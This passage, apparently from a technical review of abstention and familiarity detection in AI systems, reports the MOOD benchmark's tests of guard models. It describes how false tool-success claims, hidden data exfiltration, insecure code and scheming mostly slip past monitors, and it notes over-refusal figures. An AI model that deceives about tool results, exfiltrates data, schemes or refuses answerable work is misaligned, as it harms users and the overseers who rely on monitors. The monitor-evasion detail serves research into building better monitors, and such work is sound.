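Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, distinguishes two kinds of failure, which helps explain what an alarm has to catch. In a routing failure, a suitable expert exists but the router picks another because of a superficial resemblance. For example, a question about a physical net might go to an expert on computer networks because it contains the words "net" and "load". In a coverage failure, no suitable expert exists, but the router has to pick an expert anyway. A question about how a marketplace becomes more valuable as it gains users could go to the networking expert or one on graph theory, and neither would account for people's strategic behaviour.

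A better router can fix a routing failure, but a coverage failure requires the system to abstain or to gain a new expert. Mars expects a routing failure to produce a single confident expert, and a coverage failure to produce low scores for every expert or disagreement among them. To catch routing failures, Mars proposes running several experts with similar scores and treating disagreement as a warning.

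The paper is theoretical and reports no new data. Its proposal seems better suited to separate models that each give a full answer than to the small experts inside a layer. Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that individual experts within a layer can have almost unrelated outputs even when the combined output barely changes, so disagreement between them may be normal. Mars also warns that experts with overlapping training can share an error and so agree on a wrong answer.

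### Routers between whole models

Some services use a router to choose which complete language model answers each prompt, usually to save money. Each model's answer can be scored separately, so researchers can directly test whether a router chooses well on unfamiliar prompts.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of prompts, RouterBench and SPROUT, with recorded scores and costs for 11 and 13 models respectively. Each collection combines several benchmarks, such as a set of school mathematics problems or a multiple-choice exam. Torti and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, trained the router on the rest and tested it on the missing one. They measured utility, the answer's score minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty sizes.

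A simple router finds the 100 training prompts closest in meaning to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. When the new prompt's benchmark is in the training data, over 95% of these neighbours come from it, and the method works about as well as more complicated ones. Without that benchmark, the router does no better than always using the best single model. About 80% of the neighbours then come from a single other benchmark, which is rarely the one that best predicts how the models will compare. Prompts can be similar in topic or format and still be poor guides to which model to use.

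Torti and colleagues then adapted the idea of weighting sources by resemblance. A classifier estimates the probability $p(f \mid x)$ that prompt $x$ came from each training benchmark $f$, and the router picks the model $m$ with the highest

$$\sum_f p(f \mid x)\,\big(\bar r_{fm} - \lambda\, \bar c_{fm}\big),$$

where $\bar r_{fm}$ and $\bar c_{fm}$ are the model's average score and cost on that benchmark and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. They also tried replacing the measure of meaning with the internal state of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, after it had read the prompt.

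| Router | RouterBench, by meaning | RouterBench, by internal state | SPROUT, by meaning | SPROUT, by internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 100 prompts | 0.662 | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.773 |
| Weighted benchmarks | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.760 | 0.777 |

The best single model scored 0.662 on RouterBench and 0.758 on SPROUT. Both changes helped, so resemblance can be useful on unfamiliar tasks if measured the right way. The internal states retrieved neighbours with the same answer format as the new prompt much more often, which explains part of their advantage. Since utility includes cost, some of the gain may come from choosing cheaper models rather than from better answers.

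Other tests have found larger failures. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) tested a router that predicts which of four model sizes a prompt needs. Its accuracy fell from 78.7% on familiar prompts to 39.2% on medical exam questions. It sent 621 questions that needed a larger model to the smallest one, and made only one error in the other direction. The accuracy on familiar prompts was misleading because the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of them. One version of the router scored 79.27% without ever correctly identifying a prompt that needed a larger model, and its low calibration error of 0.012 hid this failure.

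*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on three tasks absent from their training. Two existing routers averaged 44.6% and 52.5%, while always using the largest model averaged 64.5%. On one question-answering task, both routers did worse than always using the smallest model. The paper's own router, which learns only from the results of the models it chooses, transferred better, averaging 66.1%, slightly more than the largest model.

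Milder shifts also do less damage. *LLM Router* (2026) trained routers on science and engineering questions and tested them on humanities and social science questions from the same exam. These routers scored 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points lower than routers trained on the full range of questions. The paper says its router should transfer across related domains but does not guarantee this for radically different ones. *SeLMRoute* (2026) describes a similar limit for routers that represent prompts by what they require. Such a router can handle a new benchmark if the requirements are familiar, but it has no evidence of how the candidate models perform in an entirely unseen domain.

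Routers are rarely tested under distribution shift, which the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) calls a real gap in how researchers evaluate them. The survey also describes routers that increasingly choose the most expensive model as their budgets grow, even when a cheaper one would do, which is the opposite of the failure on medical questions. The way researchers split their data can hide such behaviour. In *False Floors* (2026), which examines routing for safety, a router chose between models when the test prompts were a random sample of the data, but settled on a single model when whole groups of prompts were missing from its training.

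## Abstaining when the input is unfamiliar

When an input is unfamiliar to every expert, the most common fallback is to abstain. The designer then has to decide how unfamiliar or doubtful an input must be before the system abstains.

### Coverage, risk and Chow's rule

*Selective prediction* lets a model decline some inputs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *risk* is its error rate on those. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 80 of those answers wrong has a coverage of 80% and a risk of 10%. Neither number means much without the other, because a system can usually lower its risk by answering fewer questions.

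The model's accuracy limits what selection can achieve. Suppose a model would get 60% of all questions right, and its users want 80% of the answers they see to be right. A perfect selector would let through every right answer and enough wrong ones to make up a fifth of the total. Its coverage would be 60/80, or 75%, and only a better model could raise that.

The standard rule for declining goes back to Chow, who according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) derived the best trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, declining costs $c$, and the most likely answer is right with probability $p$. Answering costs $1-p$ on average, so the system should decline when

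$$1 - p > c.$$

If $c$ is 0.1, *Chow's rule* is to decline whenever $p$ is below 90%. The rule is optimal if $p$ is the true probability, but a model's stated confidence on an unfamiliar input may be far from the true probability.

### Hard inputs and foreign inputs

A system may have to decline an input because it is familiar but hard, or because it is out-of-distribution. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for doing both. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an OOD one. A wrong answer on a familiar input costs $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of familiar and OOD inputs, accepting $x$ adds

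$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\big(1-\max_y p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

to the expected cost, while rejecting it adds $c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Dividing both by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule, which is to reject $x$ when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\big(1-\max_y p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

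With $c_{\text{out}} = 0$ this is Chow's rule again. If $c_{\text{in}}$ is 0.1, it then rejects inputs with a confidence below about 0.89.

Suppose an input has a confidence of 0.99 and a density ratio of 10, and both costs are 0.1. A rule based on confidence alone would easily accept it. The left side of the full rule is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.008$, about ten times the threshold, so the full rule rejects it. If the density ratio were 0.5, the left side would be 0.058 and the system would answer.

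The rule also fixes the problem in the two-expert example. Suppose familiar inputs are an equal mix of A's and B's, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the earlier background density of 0.001. At $x = 1$, the density ratio is 0.008 and the system answers if its confidence is at least 0.88. At $x = 7$, the ratio is 0.45 and the required confidence rises to 0.93. At $x = 8$, the ratio is about 15, so the system abstains however confident it is. Like the density weights, the rule gives the same result in any coordinates.

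A classifier can also be more confident on an unfamiliar input than on a familiar one. Narasimhan and colleagues consider an *open-set* case, where OOD inputs belong to a class missing from the training data and the only aim is to detect them. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs might be given an image that has a 90% chance of being a fox, a 9% chance of being a cat and a 1% chance of being a dog. The classifier can only divide its probability between cat and dog, so it reports a cat with 90% confidence. A second image is certainly not a fox but could be a cat (60%) or a dog (40%), and the classifier reports a cat with 60% confidence. A confidence threshold would reject the second image before the first, even though the first is probably a fox.

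They find that, in general, the optimal rule in this case rejects an input when the classifier's confidence is *above* a threshold, the reverse of normal practice. But the threshold varies by input and depends on probabilities the classifier never learned, so a designer couldn't fix the problem by rejecting the most confident answers.

### The unknown density

A designer needs $p_{\text{out}}$, the density of inputs that nobody has collected, to apply the full rule. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) derives an optimal rule of the same form and proves that no algorithm can learn it from familiar data alone with a guarantee for every possible $p_{\text{out}}$. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might later receive foxes or X-rays, which call for different rules, and the training photographs don't show which to expect. The proof doesn't rule out detectors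 that happen to work well on the unfamiliar inputs they receive.

One way forward is to put an existing OOD score in place of the density ratio. Another is to record unlabelled inputs while the system is in use. If a share $\pi$ of them is familiar, their density $p_{\text{mix}}$ satisfies

$$\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

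A classifier that learns to tell recorded inputs from training inputs can estimate the left side. On inputs that are certainly familiar, $p_{\text{out}}$ is zero and the left side equals $\pi$, so the estimate there gives the share. If $\pi$ is 0.9 and the left side is 1.9 for a new input, its density ratio is $(1.9 - 0.9)/0.1 = 10$. However, the system has to run among foreign inputs for a while before it can recognise them.

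Narasimhan and colleagues tested both approaches on mixes of half familiar and half OOD images. They counted accepting an OOD image as three times as bad as making a mistake on a familiar one. The table shows the risk averaged over all abstention rates, and lower is better. SIRC is an earlier method that multiplies a confidence score by an OOD score. The residual score measures how much of an image's features lies outside the directions in which training images mainly vary, and the size score is the sum of the features' absolute values.

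| Method | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, textures | ImageNet, faces | ImageNet, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.318 | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.220 |
| SIRC with residual score | 0.270 | 0.355 | 0.178 | 0.219 |
| Full rule with residual score | 0.204 | 0.461 | 0.145 | 0.252 |
| Full rule with size score | 0.223 | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.270 |
| Full rule with ratio from recorded inputs | 0.289 | 0.249 | not tested | not tested |

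Some version of the full rule did best in every CIFAR-100 test, and the residual version did best on five of eight OOD sets for ImageNet. But it was worse than plain confidence on textures, so the best choice again depends on the OOD inputs. Recorded inputs helped most when they included the kind of OOD image used in the test. When textures made up only a tenth of the recording, the risk on textures was 0.218, compared with 0.402 for maximum softmax.

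### Questions from another source

The full rule counts every accepted OOD input as a mistake. That is reasonable when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a fox, but a model can often answer an unfamiliar question correctly. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, ran an early test of abstention that counted such answers as successes.

Their model learned to find answers in passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, such as trivia or news. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right but only 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the collection. Its confidence did not reflect this difference. When its confidence was 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere.

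Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a *calibrator*, a small second model that predicts whether an answer is right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one unfamiliar collection, then tested it on a different unfamiliar collection.

| What decides whether to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
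|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar questions | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| The model's confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect selector | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The detector did worst because it rejected unfamiliar questions that the model would have answered correctly. The model's own confidence, though flawed, was a better basis than familiarity for choosing which questions to answer. Including examples of one kind of unfamiliar question in training helped with another kind, although the gain over training on SQuAD alone was small.

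Accuracy averaged 80% but differed greatly between the two kinds of question. With the best calibrator in the table, about a third of the answers were to unfamiliar questions, and 40% of those were wrong, compared with 11% of the answers to SQuAD questions. A user who got an answer to an unfamiliar question could not tell that it was nearly four times as likely to be wrong.

### Language models since 2025

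*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested how well leading models of the time abstained on 20 datasets, including questions with false assumptions or too little information. Larger models were no better at this, and training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at abstaining.

How many questions a model can safely answer depends on how its confidence is measured. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters could answer 0.9% of questions on a science exam with a 10% error rate among its answers when confidence was the average log-probability of its words. That share rose to 46.3% when the model judged its own answers. The gain was much smaller on questions about common misconceptions, where self-judgement made two other models worse.

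Some developers train the model itself to say that it doesn't know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared this with a separate confidence threshold. A model trained to abstain answers a fixed share of questions, so they adjusted the threshold until both systems answered the same share. The training method, TruthRL, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero reward for abstaining. The thresholds are applied to scores from a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. The table gives risks for Qwen3-8B on three sets of factual questions.

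| Questions | Coverage | Trained to abstain | Threshold, original model | Threshold, model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 15.4% | 18.1% | 14.2% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 37.3% | 41.3% | 33.3% |
| PopQA | 20% | 31.5% | 29.9% | 25.0% |

Training to abstain helped mainly because the model also learned to answer better. Across three models, about 84% of the questions that the TruthRL models declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. A good threshold on the original model did equally well. This helps systems of several experts, since adding a threshold doesn't require retraining them. However, error rates on the answered questions remain high. On PopQA, even the best system declined four in five questions and got a quarter of the rest wrong.

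In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a fallback. The reward was 1 for a success, $c$ for a fallback and 0 for an error, so the ideal policy falls back when its chance of success is below $c$. Standard training often failed to find this policy. In a maze with an easy safe exit, the agent took the exit every time at any tested $c$ of 0.3 or more. Once it almost never tried for the goal, it had almost no successes to learn from.

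Arora and colleagues changed the objective to $(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$, where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error. The first term falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, so training always pushes the model to succeed more often. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a small model's error rate fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. These figures imply that the model then abstained on at least 73% of the problems and got at least a third of the rest wrong.

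Telling an agent that it may stop can also help. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) explicitly told 12 language models to quit when unsure during simulated tasks with tools. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03.

### Thresholds with guarantees

A designer can also choose the threshold to keep the risk below a target, such as 10%. The designer tests a threshold on labelled calibration questions and accepts it if a statistical upper bound on the error rate is below the target. With a 10% target and a bound that holds with 90% confidence, 22 correct answers out of 22 are just enough.

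The guarantee assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. It can fail when hard questions become more common, as can the calibration of confidence scores under hard routing. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a standard method exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials after the mix of groups changed. Using separate thresholds for nested groups of questions prevented this for two models on a science exam, but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points.

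Moving a threshold to a new dataset is riskier. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), transferred thresholds missed a 10% risk target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two the models abstained on nearly every question. The models' error rates on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%. At 84%, even a perfect selector could answer only 18% of the questions while meeting the target. Transfer worked better in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), where thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers kept the risk on another broadly in line with the targets.

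*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether familiarity improves such thresholds. The models chose from lists of options, and the tests included new topics, unseen classes and altered lists. With thresholds on a score learned from several signs of uncertainty, risk exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 with thresholds on the highest probability alone.

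Saeed and colleagues deliberately left distance from the training data out of this score. A score fitted to a few sample shifts would learn that answers to distant inputs are usually wrong, which was true of some shifts but not others. Some distant inputs were easy, and the model gave confident wrong answers to some knowledge questions that resembled the training data. They used distance only to choose each input's threshold, which changed the results little. As with Kamath and colleagues' detector, familiarity helped abstention less than one would expect from the safety argument.

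### Asking for help

When a system passes an input to a person, the person's answer can also help the system with later inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when an agent can learn this way without a catastrophe. At each step $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The overall probability is the product of the payoffs, so small risks compound over time. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

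The agent never observes its payoffs, so it has to rely on *local generalisation*, the assumption that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for $x$, the assumption is that for some constant $L$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many small regions, each with its own right action. The agent never asks about most of these regions, so it has to guess there.

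Their positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity. The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and proposes an action from one of the policies. It asks for help both occasionally at random and whenever the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the proposed action. This test is stricter than checking whether the input is familiar. A driving agent that has seen many wet roads would still ask before overtaking on one if the mentor had never recommended overtaking on a wet road.

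The weights limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the distance test limits how bad each difference can be. As the number of steps $T$ grows, the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. If inputs have $n$ dimensions, the gap shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of requests grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, the agent would ask on about 10% of steps with one dimension and 72% with ten. For images or text, the guarantee would be almost useless unless a few features captured everything relevant.

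*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to environments where an action can permanently change what happens next. In these environments, the number of requests for help and the total shortfall from the mentor's performance both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

Local generalisation fails when a small difference in the input reverses the right action. Two medical records may be identical except for a line about an allergy, yet a drug that helps one patient could kill the other. If the records are 0.01 apart and the payoffs differ by almost 1, $L$ has to be about 100, and the guaranteed gap grows in proportion to $L$. The assumption only has to hold for some representation of the inputs, but the agent must measure distances in that representation. An agent using a network that barely separates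 dogs from cats, like the one in the earlier test, would apply advice about one to the other.

### What abstaining costs

A cautious system may decline questions that it could answer. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined every question that it should have declined, but also 36% of those it was expected to answer. Mistral-Small-3.2 declined 94% of the first group and 4% of the second, so heavy over-refusal isn't inevitable. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Benchmarks can encourage either over-refusal or guessing. One that counts only right answers favours guessing, which is why *AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores wrong guesses below abstentions.

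Handing inputs to people works only if enough people are free to respond. One event can give every copy of a system unfamiliar inputs at once, so requests for help may arrive together. This happened in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. A guarantee like Plaut and colleagues' limits the total number of requests, but not how many arrive in the same hour.

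Stopping can itself be dangerous. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. It also began giving them information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

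Chow's rule can account for this danger if it treats declining as more harmful in some situations than in others. If declining is half as bad as an error, a system should decline only when its confidence is below 50%, and if declining is just as bad as an error, it should never decline. But a car in an unfamiliar situation would have to estimate how harmful stopping there would be, and that estimate could be as unreliable as its other predictions.

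## Whether familiar inputs get safe behaviour

A system could measure familiarity well, pick a competent expert, abstain when no expert fits, and still do harm. Premise 4, that a competent component behaves safely, would rule this out. But familiarity and safety are separate properties, so an exchange with a language model can fall into any of four cases.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | A knock-knock joke in English | A cheerful message that a playlist is ready, after the attempt to create it failed |
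| Looks unfamiliar | The same joke in Swahili | Private reasoning in which the model plans to lead the user into danger |

Familiarity weighting can only help with exchanges that are both unfamiliar and unsafe. An alarm on the harmless Swahili joke wastes someone's time. The false message about the playlist sets off no alarm and, worse, the system trusts the expert more because the exchange looks familiar. How much familiarity weighting improves safety therefore depends on how often real failures look unfamiliar.

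### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. Its benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests *guard models*, classifiers that estimate how likely a conversation is to be unsafe, and measures whether a familiarity score improves them. It has no experts or router.

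Existing guard models have trained on so many known failures that a tester would struggle to find a new one. Feng and colleagues got round this by training their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. A language model wrote answers to ordinary and harmful prompts at chosen levels of harm, and another model rated the results. The researchers then tested the guard models on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of training:

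- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training
- false claims about tools, such as reporting success after an error
- hidden tool use, such as emailing a user's data to someone else while answering a question about prime numbers
- code with security holes
- scheming, in which the model's visible reasoning contains a harmful plan
- extreme flattery
- attempts to control the user.

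An audit by a language model found the defining property of each failure in at least 92.8% of the test conversations it sampled and at most 7.8% of the training ones. Most of the training matches were mistakes by the auditing model.

To add familiarity, Feng and colleagues combined two scores:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

A higher guard score means that the conversation looks more dangerous, and a higher OOD score means that it looks less familiar. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the system flags any total above 5. A conversation with a guard score of −2, a fairly confident "safe", and a distance of 60 from the training data totals 4 and passes. A second conversation with the same guard score but a distance of 90 totals 7 and is flagged. The OOD score discounts a "safe" verdict on unfamiliar material but doesn't cancel it. With a guard score of −6, the second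 conversation would total 3 and pass.

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce the number of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so the choice used no examples of the withheld failures. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The two OOD scores were the perplexity of a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations and the Mahalanobis distance from those conversations in the guard model's own features. The table gives the share of conversations flagged, with guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model.

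| Conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
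| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the rows above | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Adding both scores raised average recall, the share of unsafe conversations caught, from 38.8% to 45.7%. These published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven withheld failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Familiarity therefore carries some information about safety, but the best combination still missed about six in ten of the new failures.

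The gain is worth having because the alternatives need more compute or work less well. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both OOD scores averaged 36.7%, about the same as a 32-billion-parameter model with neither (36.0%). Taking the highest score from five separately trained guard models did slightly worse than using one, since their outputs were highly correlated. But the gain varies a lot. Adding both scores to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model raised its average by only 0.4 points, possibly because Feng and colleagues had not tuned its training separately.

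### New failures that look familiar

Insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception almost always escaped detection. Although they were absent from the guard model's training data, the detectors rated most of them as familiar enough to pass.

Perplexity misses lies such as "Your playlist has been created" after an error message, because it averages over the whole conversation. The sentence is ordinary, and only the error message shows that it is false. Suppose that five tokens in a 300-token conversation each have a log-probability 4 lower than usual. The average log-probability then falls by only $20/300 = 0.067$, which raises perplexity by 7%. Flattery is easier to catch because gushing words appear throughout the answer.

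Mahalanobis distance misses them because of what the guard model has learned to represent. Feng and colleagues looked at the directions in which a guard model's features varied most and found that familiar conversations fell mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and attempts to control the user also fell along this line, although the model had never trained on them. The researchers' explanation is that a network can merge things its training never required it to tell apart, as the earlier network did with dogs and cats. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and counted as safe, so training never required the guard model to check an assistant's report against the tool's response.

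Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains on tool deception and insecure code, which lay further from that line, but the absolute gains were tiny. For the 32-billion-parameter model in the analysis, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%.

Among methods that didn't use a guard model, the best at catching hidden tool use was a general instruction-following model that rated each conversation against written rules, without comparing it to training data. It caught 14.7% of these cases. Its overall average was only 18.2%, too low to make it a replacement, but the result suggests that some failures are easier to find by checking what the assistant did than by measuring how unusual the text looks.

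### Teaching the detector that Swahili is harmless

The Swahili conversations were machine translations of safe ones. With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of them but only 1.8% of the insecure code. The security holes were dangerous but hard to see in the features, where the harmless change of language was obvious. If one conversation in a hundred was in a new language like this, false alarms would roughly double, from 1% of all safe conversations to 2%.

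Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define familiarity for the Mahalanobis detector. False alarms on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. They conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless.

The fix could also hide unsafe conversations in Swahili. Suppose that Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations from the rest along one feature, and that 20 of them are added to 10,000 others. The variance of that feature rises from 1 to about 21, so a Swahili conversation's distance along it falls from 100 to about 22 standard deviations. The same would be true of a Swahili conversation in which the assistant encourages self-harm, because the calculation depends only on the language.

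The guard model might still catch that conversation, but its record on Swahili is little evidence either way. On its own it flagged none of the harmless Swahili, either because it understood the language or because it rated everything in Swahili as safe. The benchmark has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so Feng and colleagues did not test which explanation is right or how the 20 examples affect recall in Swahili. The steady average of 44.8% comes from other test sets. Translating the familiar unsafe conversations into Swahili and running the monitor on them before and after the change would settle both questions with little work.

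### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning researchers found failures in scenes that were almost familiar several years earlier. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

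In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and only touching it earned a reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Moving right had always led to the coin during training, and was apparently easier to learn than seeking the coin itself.

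A success rate alone would have hidden much of the problem. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path.

Langosco and colleagues did not test a familiarity detector, so one can only guess how it would have done. The altered levels had the same kinds of scenery and the same enemies, with only the coin out of place, so the agent's features may barely have changed. The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave about the same estimates whether or not a coin was in view. An alarm based on those estimates would have given no useful warning.

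The agent's critic and the part that chooses its actions had learned different goals. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. In another test, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Each object shared one feature with the yellow line, and nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

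*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related case in which an agent learned during training to visit spheres in the right order by following a red guide. When a new guide visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and ignored the penalties.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes such cases. It calls a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the true goal and pursuing the substitute lead to different results. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment. The risk is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one.

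Suppose distinguishing levels make up a fraction $\alpha = 0.001$ of training levels and $\beta = 0.99$ of deployment levels, and an agent fails on all of them and succeeds on all the others. Its failure rate is 0.1% in training and 99% in deployment. By average loss on its own domain, the measure used in the theorem for density weighting, this agent is an excellent expert. The theorem still holds, because distinguishing levels are 990 times as common in deployment and the corresponding bound on the loss is $990 \times 0.001 = 0.99$, which equals the deployment failure rate. To give warning, a detector would have to pick out a feature that appeared in only one in a thousand training levels.

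### How far broader training helps

The obvious remedy is to include more training examples that distinguish the intended goal from cues that usually accompany it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in mazes where the goal was always somewhere in one corner region, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

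*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher on neural models of the brain, illustrates why the choice of training examples matters with a network trained to recognise forks with three to five tines and then shown one with six. The fork's material, overall shape and lighting are familiar. Only the number of tines is new, but the decision depends on that number. A distance that adds up differences over hundreds of features could easily be small for this fork, so the fork would count as familiar. The essay recommends training on rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control. It also warns that what the model learns from these examples might not last if it conflicts with the rest of its training, and that broader data probably won't solve the problem alone.

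Feng and colleagues tested whether training guard models on more varied data helps them catch new kinds of failure. For each kind of failure, they trained one guard model on the original data plus data from the six other kinds. They compared it with six narrower models, each trained on one of the other kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. Any advantage for the single model should come from the variety of its data, not just from one test set's resemblance to another.

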